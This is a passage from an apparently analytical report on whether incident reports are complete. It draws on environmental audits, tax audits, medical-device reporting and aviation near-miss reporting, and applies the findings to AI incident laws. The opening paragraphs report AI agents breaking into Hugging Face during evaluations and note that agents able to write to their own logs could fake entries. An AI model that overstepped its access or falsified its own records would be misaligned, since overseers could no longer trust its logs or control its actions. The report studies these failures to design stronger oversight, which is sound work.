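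A chain of hashes reveals changes to a log but does not show that the log was complete or truthful to begin with. If a system never recorded an event, the chain will be intact without it. An AI agent that can write to its own log could also fake entries, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, and the hashes would not expose them. The recording system therefore has to be outside the agents' control.

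Some logs will not exist. In its July account, Anthropic says it "generally" stores records of benchmark evaluations, which leaves room for exceptions. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, calls for continuous monitoring and persistent records of what agents do. If a company has no logs for a period, an auditor should report the number of incidents as unknown, not zero.

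### Privacy, trade secrets and the terms of access

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict auditors' access. Transcripts of a consumer chatbot contain private conversations, and technical records may reveal how a company builds its models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even someone who can only send a model questions may be able to extract its training data or copy some of its abilities.

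Privacy is less of an obstacle for internal evaluations, where the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed took place. Anthropic ran its evaluations on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data. For consumer products, an auditor could run a search program on the company's own computers and take away only the flagged passages, with names removed. The auditor would need to verify that the program had searched every record, for example by comparing the number of records and their hashes with those the regulator holds.

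Narrow terms of access can make it impossible to test for omissions. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Investigators need more freedom to look for unreported incidents. Anthropic's later agreement with the evaluator METR is more suitable because it includes transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

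*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. It proposes standard levels of assurance, so that readers know what they have to assume to trust an audit's conclusions. For a completeness audit, one of those assumptions might be that the company gave the auditor every log.

Goyal and colleagues also tested how much access auditors need, using small neural networks as simulated auditors. In one test, a developer sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The auditors detected this substitution much better when they could see the model's internal calculations. When they estimated whether a model treated two groups equally, extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. The researchers conclude that a company and an auditor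 can sometimes trade one resource for another. They suggest access to logs as an extension but did not test it. The substitution test used small classifiers, not frontier models.

### Self-reports compared with inspections

The Norwegian environmental agency ran an experiment that compared self-reports with inspections among companies that imported goods such as toys and electronics from Asia. The goods could contain hazardous substances, and the agency had hardly enforced the rules on them before 2007. From about 2,000 companies, it randomly chose some for an on-site audit and others for a self-audit. Both audits used the same form, but an official filled it in on site, while self-audited companies filled it in themselves and posted it back.

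Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed 114 on-site audits and 420 self-audits from the first three rounds. The agency found violations in 54% of the on-site audits but only 30% of the self-audits. It had assigned the audits at random, so the true share of violators should have been about the same in both groups. Self-audits therefore revealed 44% fewer violators per audit than on-site audits did. (Telle writes 80% fewer, but 80% is how many more the on-site audits found.) Some companies that failed to report violations may have misunderstood the rules instead of hiding violations, and the on-site audits probably missed some violations too.

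The agency also sent randomly chosen companies a letter announcing that audits would become more frequent. Inspectors later found violations at 41% of the companies that received the letter and 33% of those that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Actual audits had a clearer effect. The violation rate was 26% among companies audited the year before and 41% among the rest, and on-site audits reduced it more than self-audits did. Telle suggests that the letter failed because the agency usually gave violators a warning first, so companies could wait to comply until it caught them.

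*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. Evasion was close to zero for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the authority, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported.

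The following year, the Danish authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. According to Telle, it told some of them the chance of an audit was 50% or 100%, yet the taxpayers' reports improved surprisingly little. Together with the Norwegian letter, this suggests that announcing more audits is a weak substitute for carrying them out or obtaining independent records.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

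Telle proposes that regulators could require companies to hire consultants to approve their self-audits. This can work badly when companies choose and pay the consultants, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Auditors and factory managers told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

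Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. About half continued under the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000.
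- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about 10 days later and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their measurements matched these back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

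Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. Accurate reports had consequences because the regulator already reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, and it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the factories in the year before the experiment.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not separate the effects of each one. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors in the new system began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the pay helped, but all of these auditors started receiving it at the same time.

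Independent auditors made the reports more truthful, but the new system did not lead more factories to submit them. In the first year, 70% of factories under the new system submitted an audit, compared with 74% under the old one. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some factories claimed that the rules did not apply to them, and others did not file.

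### Applying the results to AI

The Danish findings suggest that AI regulators should collect records from organisations other than the developer. Cloud providers, evaluation contractors and software registry operators all see part of what AI agents do. But a duty to report known incidents would not be enough. The same contractor built the evaluations behind all four Anthropic incidents, and neither company knew that the environments were connected to the internet. Danish employers report wages routinely, whether or not they suspect tax evasion. The closest equivalent for AI would be automatic records of every outside connection from a test environment, held by someone other than the developer.

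A regulator could also adopt much of the Gujarat system by choosing the auditors, paying them from fees charged to developers, and having a second team check their work. This would require legislation in California, which dropped audits from SB 53, although the state's November plan includes an option for the state to assign evaluators. If the regulator also paid auditors for accuracy, it would be better to reward them for agreeing with the second team and for finding planted incidents. A bonus for each incident found would give them a reason to exaggerate minor events.

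Back-checks would be less informative for AI than they were in Gujarat. An engineer can return to a chimney 10 days later and measure roughly the same pollution, but an AI incident may have ended in minutes, so the second team can only reread the records. If the records are false or incomplete, both teams may reach the same wrong answer.

Two engineers can also agree on whether smoke contains more than 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, but it is harder to agree on whether an event meets SB 53's definition, as the dispute over the Hugging Face breach showed. When the second team disagrees with the first, the cause may be a careless auditor or just an ambiguous law. Clearer definitions would make both the audits and the pay for accuracy fairer.

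AI regulators could not easily repeat these experiments to test their own audits. Norwegian inspectors found violations in more than half of their visits, and Gujarat had hundreds of factories to compare. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and Anthropic's July review found one affected run in every 23,500. If developers with state-assigned auditors reported four incidents in a year and the others reported two, the difference could easily be chance. A regulator would learn more by measuring how many planted incidents each auditor finds.

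## How complete and timely medical-device reports are

The AI reporting laws are too new for anyone to have measured how well companies comply with them. US medical-device makers have had a similar duty since December 1984, and researchers have studied how late their reports arrive and how many problems go unreported.

A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it learns that one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets a deadline of 30 calendar days, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection or the agency has asked for faster reports on that type of event. Hospitals and nursing homes have 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer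 alone. They do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, and more than 95% of them come from manufacturers.

The device rules specify when the reporting deadline starts to run and how much evidence triggers a report, both of which SB 53 leaves open. Under eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803* (2024), the 30 days begin when any employee of the manufacturer becomes aware of a reportable event, so a company cannot delay the start until its lawyers have reviewed the event. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a report when information "from any source" reasonably suggests that the device may have caused harm, even without proof that the device was at fault. Manufacturers must also keep a file of complaints and assess whether each one is reportable, so an inspector can pick complaints from the file and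 check whether the matching reports exist.

### Late reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) measured how long manufacturers took to report by comparing the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. It covered the 4,432,548 initial reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. These reports described 13,587 deaths, about 1.6 million injuries and 2.9 million malfunctions.

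| Time from notification to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, demonstrably missed the deadline. The journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, states that more than 1.2 million did, but over half of those had missing or invalid dates, so some of them may have been on time.

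The late reports included 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class. Manufacturers seem to have reported deaths somewhat faster than other events, since 7% of all death reports were demonstrably late, compared with 14% of malfunction reports.

Three companies filed more than half of the late reports. Becton Dickinson filed 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1% (Schneider, 2025, *Study*). The late reports often arrived in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of them. Its manufacturer had steadily filed other reports about it on time, then sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Until that month, an official checking the monitor's record would have had no reason to suspect that reports were missing.

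A BD spokesperson told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million service records dating from 2018, not from customer complaints. The company did the review after an inspection in March 2020 and found events it had not reported. If so, the inspection made the record more complete but made BD look less punctual. BD filed about 151,000 late reports. If it had never filed them, the industry-wide share of late reports would have been about 12.5% instead of 16%.

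A study of lateness cannot count the events that manufacturers never reported, and it may make companies that leave events out look more punctual. If a manufacturer has 1,000 reportable events and reports 900 on time and 100 late, its punctuality rate is 90%. If it never reports those 100 events, its rate is 100%, so a regulator that ranked companies on punctuality alone would reward it for underreporting.

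The study probably also undercounts late reports. Manufacturers supply the notification dates, so a company could make a late report look on time by entering a later one. MAUDE also does not show which reports were due within five working days, so the study would count such a report as on time even if it arrived on day 20.

Everhart and colleagues accept that some delays may reflect the time a manufacturer needs to verify an event and gather details. But the regulations do not allow late reports for that reason, and the deadline seems workable, since 71% of reports met it. They recommend that the FDA send warning letters, then take stronger enforcement action, which can include seizing products and prosecuting companies. They also propose requiring the notification date on the electronic form and publishing a list of the manufacturers with the most late reports. If such a list covered only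 lateness, a company in BD's position would have a reason not to search its old records.

### Problems that never reached the regulator

In 1985, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, looked for unreported problems by surveying staff at a nationally representative sample of community hospitals with at least 50 beds. Of the 2,038 hospitals, 81% responded. GAO asked staff about the most significant problem they had had in 1984 with one of ten kinds of device, such as infusion pumps, replacement heart valves and anaesthesia machines. If staff had told an outside organisation about the problem, GAO contacted that organisation, then anyone that organisation had told, and so on until it reached the FDA or could trace the report no further.

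GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) found that 99% of device problems in hospitals never reached the FDA. Chelimsky, the head of the GAO division responsible, gave a breakdown in testimony to Congress, also titled *Medical Devices* (1987). GAO estimated from its sample that there were 1,175 problems. Hospitals had reported 593 of them, about 51%, to an outside organisation such as the manufacturer, a distributor or the FDA. Manufacturers had only 12% of the problems in their central files, and the FDA had less than 1%.

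Much of this loss could have happened without anyone concealing reports. Hospital staff made 83% of their outside reports orally, and more than half of the reports meant for manufacturers went only to regional offices. Others went to independent distributors, which had no duty to pass them on. A manufacturer's head office could have reported everything in its files and still left out most of what hospitals knew.

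Hospital staff were less likely to report serious problems outside the hospital than minor ones. They reported fewer than half of the problems that had injured a patient, and did not report the one death in the survey. They were almost twice as likely to report a problem if the device was under a warranty or service contract, which suggests that many were trying to get the device repaired rather than warn other hospitals. More than half did not know that they could report to the FDA.

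GAO's 1% figure does not measure how many companies broke the law, because manufacturers had to report problems only from the last weeks of 1984 and hospitals did not have to report them at all. A panel of experts had also chosen the ten devices because they were likely to cause problems, and many of the problems were too minor for the later rule to cover. But 37% of the problems could have caused serious injury or death. Even if every report the FDA received was about one of these, it would have received reports of fewer than 3% of them.

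### What changed after the survey

GAO expected the 1984 rule to improve reporting only slightly, because manufacturers can report only the problems they hear about. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that only about 25% of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. GAO could not determine how many of the others were breaking the rule, since some may have had nothing to report.

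Recalls offered a rough check on whether incident reports were complete. GAO's *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases* found that almost half of class I recalls, the most serious kind, had no associated incident report. Some of the manufacturers may have found the defect before it hurt anyone. Even so, incident reports could not have given early warning of these recalls, and an official could have asked each manufacturer what it knew before the recall.

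Congress extended the duty to hospitals, nursing homes and distributors in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that manufacturers filed almost four times as many reports in the four fiscal years from 1991 as in the previous four. Better reporting is a likely explanation, but there may be others. GAO also found that the FDA did not systematically ensure that reported problems were resolved, so the extra reports did not provide the early warning Congress had wanted.

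Health workers still appear to report few of the problems they see. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. These figures come from different sets of surveys, and the results varied widely, so they indicate a large gap but don't measure it precisely.

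### Reports the FDA kept out of MAUDE

For about two decades, MAUDE also lacked millions of reports that manufacturers had filed. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* reports that Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, searched the database after a surgical stapler locked during an operation, but found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

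The missing reports were in a separate FDA database. In 1997, the agency began letting some manufacturers send periodic spreadsheets of well-known problems instead of individual reports, which it called alternative summary reporting. It granted 108 of these exemptions, according to Endovascular Today's *CDRH Provides Statement on Efforts to Increase Transparency in Medical Device Reporting*. The programme made sense because about 15 staff members were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many nearly identical, and a spreadsheet made it easier to notice a new problem or a sudden increase in an old one. But the public could not see the spreadsheets, and Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

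In 2016, the FDA's public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while the agency's hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A researcher who compared surgeons' accounts with MAUDE would reasonably have concluded that manufacturers were withholding almost all reports, even though the FDA had them. Anyone who estimates completeness from a public database therefore needs to ask the regulator which reports the database omits.

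The exemptions also distorted trends. Medtronic's public reports about surgical staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after it lost its exemption. The rise may largely reflect a change in where the company sent its reports rather than a sudden safety crisis.

The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old data. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents, including 2.4 million involving blood glucose meters and 2.1 million involving dental implants. It also found 59 deaths that manufacturers had reported this way against the rules, and only eight of those reports appeared to have been revised later. The FDA replied that ineligible deaths made up 0.001% of the reports and that it had contacted manufacturers when it noticed them. Although that share is tiny, full reports mattered most for these deaths.

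Manufacturers can still combine some events in a single report. A successor programme accepts quarterly summaries of malfunctions, but not of deaths or serious injuries, and MedTech Dive notes that these summaries appear in MAUDE. Other exemptions for summary reports remain in use, according to UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late*.

HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues of 6,308 summary reports, covering 159,503 events, that manufacturers filed between July 2019 and June 2025. Manufacturers filed 55% of the summaries late, and 57% of the summaries did not identify any problem with the device or its use. In 423 summaries, the manufacturer entered "1" as the number of events, so anyone adding up that field would miss 11,902 events. The AI Office could undercount incidents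 in the same way when it receives the combined reports that the EU's Code of Practice allows.

### Devices that use AI

Some reports in MAUDE already concern AI. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the system's first three years or so. The manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, and the FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other harmful events. These reports describe at least 10 injured patients, including two who had strokes after surgeons accidentally damaged an artery.

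Reports per year rose roughly ninefold, but that does not prove that AI made the device more dangerous. Surgeons may have used it in many more operations or become more willing to report problems. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, argues that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links it or its AI to any injury. Nobody has confirmed the reports, so the company may be right about the cause. But the law requires a report if the device *may* have contributed, so a manufacturer that waited for proof would report too late.

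MAUDE is poorly suited to identifying incidents caused by AI. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* lists the main contents of a record as the device, manufacturer, event type, dates and written descriptions. None of these fields records whether AI was involved, so a researcher has to identify the AI devices separately and then read the descriptions for signs that the software was at fault.

AI errors can also be harder to notice than mechanical failures. Reuters found one report alleging that a heart monitor overlooked abnormal heartbeats. If a monitor misses a dangerous rhythm, the patient and doctor may never find out, so the manufacturer receives no complaint to assess. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports about stand-alone medical software among 5.1 million in MAUDE from 2015 to 2019. Unnoticed errors could be part of the reason, though there were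 also far fewer such products then.

Recalls provide some evidence from outside the incident reports. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of the device's authorisation. Reuters reported that this was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. An official could check whether incident reports had preceded each of these recalls, as GAO did with earlier recalls in the 1980s.

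### Looking for harm in health records

MAUDE is a passive surveillance system, in which an authority waits for others to send it reports. In active surveillance, officials or researchers search data that hospitals and insurers already collect. Suppose insurance claims show that surgeons removed an implant from 300 patients within a year of implanting it, but the manufacturer has reported only 90 injuries. The FDA then has at least 210 cases to ask about. Some removals will be unrelated to any defect, but the FDA no longer depends on the manufacturer to learn about them.

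The search works only if the records identify the device, so Everhart and colleagues propose adding each device's unique identifier to insurance claims and electronic health records. An editorial published with their study treats MAUDE as a useful supplement to active surveillance.

For AI-enabled devices, health records could reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time. If a patient is diagnosed with cancer six months after an AI system found nothing on a scan, a researcher could have specialists re-examine the scan. The researcher would need to know which version of the software analyzed it, because an update can change how the system behaves.

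A registry that enrols every patient with a particular device is another form of active surveillance. The FDA required one for the Sapien 3, an artificial heart valve made by Edwards Lifesciences, and the company used it to report more than 1,800 deaths between 2016 and 2019. The registry recorded deaths whether or not anyone suspected the valve, but an FDA spokeswoman told KFF Health News that registry data often lack the detail of a full death report. The company filed these deaths in summaries, some covering hundreds of patients, with almost no detail available to the public.

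GAO had recommended a less expensive option in 1986, recruiting a representative sample of hospitals to report problems directly to manufacturers. The Department of Health and Human Services objected that a similar effort in 1980 had failed because hospitals were reluctant and money was short. GAO answered that hospitals had since become more willing and that a sample might cost little more than the existing system.

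Neither claims data nor registries would reveal most near misses. If an infusion pump stops and a nurse replaces it before the patient is harmed, the insurer has nothing to record. Malfunctions made up 65% of the reports that Everhart and colleagues examined. To check whether malfunction reports are complete, an inspector would still need the manufacturer's complaint files and service records.

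## How many aviation events go unreported

The United States has collected reports of aviation near misses since 1976. Researchers have compared some kinds of aviation report with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone filing a report, such as dead birds on a runway. Others have asked pilots in confidence what they didn't report.

### How ASRS protects the people who report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

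The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, funded the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It asked the space agency NASA to run the system because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Anyone in aviation can send in a report, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how reports are handled.

1. The reporter fills in a form with a strip that carries their name and contact details.
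2. A NASA analyst screens the report and can contact the reporter with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. It may then add the report to a public database or send an alert to whoever can fix the hazard.

The FAA does not ask for the reporter's identity and cannot use the report as evidence of a violation. It can still act if it learns of the violation another way, and then the stamped strip becomes valuable. The FAA may record a violation but will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided that all of these conditions hold:

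- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the competence to do the job.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports to ASRS are confidential unless they describe an accident or a crime. NASA forwards those to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, and it tells people not to send them to ASRS.

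For a pilot, this is a better offer than the reduced penalties in the economic theory of self-reporting, because reporting does not make detection more likely and removes most of the penalty if the violation is detected anyway. In return for the information, the FAA agrees not to use it against the person who supplied it.

ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and now usually gets more than 10,000 a month. But the FAA warns that awareness of the system and willingness to report differ between groups, and that nobody verifies most of the accounts, so it advises against using them to measure trends. For example, air traffic controllers used to send in about 1% of the reports. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, their reports rose to about 10% of the previous annual intake in 2010 and 2011, after a new reporting programme for controllers began. The increase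 probably came mostly from the new programme rather than from a rise in incidents.

Voluntary reports are much more useful for explaining events than for counting them. A radar track can show that an aircraft descended too early, but the pilot can explain which words in the clearance were confusing. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* therefore treats such reports as a complement to mandatory and automatic data. ACSF (2026) reviewed a voluntary programme for business aviation and found that the programme's data were useful for locating risk but not yet good enough to measure how much risk had changed.

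Confidentiality also makes it harder to check how complete the database is. To find out whether it includes a known near miss, a researcher needs details such as the flight and the exact time, which NASA removes to protect the reporter.

### Mandatory reports in the United States and the EU

ASRS does not replace mandatory reporting. US aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as in-flight fires, but this requirement does not cover most near misses.

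The EU requires much more reporting. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, covers events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, including near-collisions and fatigue that could affect a crew's ability to fly safely. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff have 72 hours to report such an event, normally to their own organisation. The organisation then has 72 hours after learning of the event to notify the authority.

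The regulation combines this duty with "just culture", the principle that front-line staff should not be punished for honest mistakes that are in keeping with their training and experience. Employers may not retaliate against staff who file a report or are mentioned in one. Authorities generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they learned of only through a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law can still apply.

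European and American pilots therefore get different protection. The EU rule stops an authority from using a report to start a case over a violation it would not otherwise have known about. The ASRS waiver applies when the FAA discovers a pilot's violation independently. ASRS also lets a pilot report without the airline knowing, whereas a European pilot's mandatory report usually goes to the airline first.

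### What pilots said they had not reported

Shortly before the EU regulation took effect, *Pilots' Willingness to Report Aviation Incidents* (Haslbeck, Schmidt-Moll and Schubert, 2015) measured underreporting at one airline. Pilots stated how many events of 35 kinds they had experienced in the past year (*m*) and how many they had reported (*n*). The underreporting rate was the share they had not reported, 1 − *n*/*m*.

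Pilots also graded each event by how well the crew had contained its consequences. The researchers calculated one rate from all events and a lower one that excluded events the crew had fully contained. The table gives both rates for some of the 35 kinds of event.

| Event | Number experienced | Unreported, all events | Unreported, lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong take-off data or performance calculation | 156 | 100% | 100% |
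| Deviation from standard procedures | 2,707 | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Landing from an unstable approach | 103 | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Fatigue, illness or stress | 687 | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Unruly passengers | 108 | 81.5% | 16.7% |
| Too close to another aircraft in flight | 34 | 73.5% | 25.0% |
| Near miss on the ground | 18 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Bird strike | 123 | 45.5% | Not available |
| Visible smoke on board | 5 | 20.0% | Not available |
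| Runway incursion | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The lower estimates of underreporting are minimums because they appear to treat every report as if it concerned a more serious event. The figures imply that pilots filed 20 reports about unruly passengers. That gives a reporting rate of 18.5% for all 108 events, or 83.3% for the 24 more serious ones if all 20 reports concerned those. The lower estimate could not be calculated for bird strikes because pilots had filed about 67 reports but experienced only 36 serious strikes.

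Pilots mostly reported things that happened to them, such as bird strikes and smoke, and rarely their own mistakes. Nobody reported any of the 156 errors in take-off data, although a wrong figure can leave an aircraft too slow to take off safely. Haslbeck and colleagues point out that an airline that relied on these reports would also underestimate fatigue compared with near-collisions.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. The researchers approached 120 pilots from a single airline who were waiting for a compulsory simulator experiment, and 86 answered. The other 34 might have had different reporting habits. The pilots had to recall a whole year of flying, and they disagreed about what counted as an event. Some listed up to 1,000 deviations from procedure while others listed none, so one pilot could account for more than a third of the 2,707 in the table. Many of the events were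 also too minor for the law to require a report.

The gap for fatigue, illness and stress is too large for these problems to explain easily. Pilots counted 338 of the more serious cases and filed about 13 reports. If half of the 338 were exaggerated or not worth reporting, about 92% of the rest would still be unreported.

Short-haul pilots complained most about complicated, time-consuming reporting software, followed by negative feedback from their superiors and the lack of any resulting change. Long-haul pilots put negative feedback first. Fear of the regulator was not among the main reasons pilots gave, and immunity from penalties would not have fixed the software or improved their managers' reactions. Nearly half of the pilots (47%) were writing fewer reports than ten years earlier, and only 3% were writing more.

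### NASA's attempt to count events by telephone

NASA had tried a similar approach on a much larger scale in the early 2000s with the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). Trained interviewers telephoned a sample of airline and private pilots and asked how many hours and flights they had flown in a recent period, such as the past 60 days, and how many safety-related events of various kinds they had seen. Dividing events by flights or hours would give a rate that did not depend on whether anyone had filed a report.

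In October 2007, the Associated Press reported that pilots in NASA's survey had described at least twice as many bird strikes, near mid-air collisions and runway incursions as other government systems recorded. Either those systems missed at least half of these events or the survey overcounted them. NASA had refused to release the data, partly because it might damage public confidence in airlines, but released an edited version after criticism in Congress.

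The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, then reviewed the survey in *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). It advised against using the data to measure rates or trends in safety, as Wood reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (2009).

One problem was that pilots may have overstated their flight hours, which would make the calculated event rate too low. The National Academies noted that 15% of pilots in one group claimed more than 150 hours in 60 days, even though regulations and airline schedules made 150 to 200 hours unlikely. Some claimed 400 to 600.

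Rare events caused a different problem. Most pilots had seen no engine failures, so a few mistaken answers could change the estimate greatly. If 5 of 10,000 pilots had an engine failure in the past 60 days, and another 5 mention one from three months ago, the estimated rate doubles even though 99.95% of the pilots answered correctly. The higher NAOMS counts are therefore weak evidence of how much the official systems missed.

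The council did not reject surveys in general. *Sample Surveys*, a chapter of the same National Academies assessment, explains that a well-designed random sample can yield statistically valid rates, while ASRS cannot, however many reports it collects, because people choose whether to report. A random sample can also cover private flying, about which other data are scarce. But successful surveys take years to refine. The US crime survey ran for more than a decade before the government began phasing in major changes to its questions.

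### Dead birds and engine records

Bird strikes leave physical evidence, so researchers can count them without relying on anyone's memory or honesty. Staff at John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York searched the runways every day for carcasses. They counted any bird found within 61 metres of a runway centreline as an unreported strike, unless it matched a report or had died of another cause.

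*Reporting Bias in Bird Strikes at John F Kennedy International Airport* (Barras and Dolbeer, 2000) analysed 20 years of these searches. Of 3,484 strikes between 1979 and 1998, people had reported 462, or 13.3%. *Biases in bird strike statistics based on pilot reports* (Linnell, 1999) describes a similar comparison at an airport in Hawaii, where pilots had reported 25% of 526 strikes.

Carcass counts also have errors. Searchers may miss birds that fell further away, which makes reporting look more complete than it was. Some of the birds they find may have died in a jet's exhaust without touching an aircraft. Barras and Dolbeer argue that such a bird was still close enough to be a danger, but its death would not strictly be an unreported strike.

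The reported strikes at Kennedy were also unrepresentative. About 65% involved more than one bird, compared with 10% of the unreported ones. In the combined record, strikes on laughing gulls rose from 2 to 135 a year between 1979 and 1990, but people reported at most 11 in any of those years. Someone reading only the reports would have noticed the increase but badly underestimated its size.

Reporting to the FAA's national wildlife strike database later improved, even though it remained voluntary. Dolbeer (2009), in *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1*, compared the database with the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney's list of cases where birds were sucked into engines. The database included 128 of the 299 listed cases (43%) from 1990–1994 and 247 of the 297 (83%) from 2004–2008.

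Both percentages come from the same kind of comparison, so they are good evidence that reporting improved. They probably overstate the share of all bird strikes that get reported, since a bird in an engine is harder to overlook than one that bounces off a wing.

Dolbeer's estimate of the share of all strikes reported at passenger airports was much lower, at 39% in 2004–2008. Twenty-seven airports with well-established wildlife programmes reported 29.23 strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings, while the average across all 522 airports was 11.29. If the 27 airports recorded every strike and the others had the same true rate, the reports covered 11.29 / 29.23, or 39%, of strikes. But airports with many birds may be more likely to set up strong programmes. If so, the others had fewer strikes to report and the true figure was above 39%. Any strikes that the 27 airports missed would lower the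 estimate.

Earlier studies had estimated that about 20% of wildlife strikes were reported in the 1990s, but they used different methods, so the reporting rate may not have exactly doubled. In a later update, Dolbeer estimated 42% for 2004–2008 and 47% for 2009–2013, according to AIN's *Wildlife Strike Reports Continue Increase* (2015).

Some journalists mistook better reporting of wildlife strikes for greater danger. *The National Wildlife Strike Database* (Dolbeer, Begier and Weller, 2018) shows that reported strikes on commercial aircraft doubled from about 4,000 in 2000 to 8,000 in 2015, while damaging strikes near airports fell from 398 to 259. The paper advises against judging an airport by its total number of reported strikes, because some airports report strikes involving even the smallest birds. In 2024, 22,372 strikes on civil aircraft were reported, and only 4% caused damage, compared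 with 18% in 1995, according to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025).

Dolbeer concluded in 2009 that mandatory reporting of bird strikes was unnecessary because voluntary reports were good enough to track national trends. That may not be true of other kinds of event, because pilots risk less by reporting a bird strike, which is rarely their fault, than by reporting a mistake in the take-off data.

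### Automatic records of near-collisions

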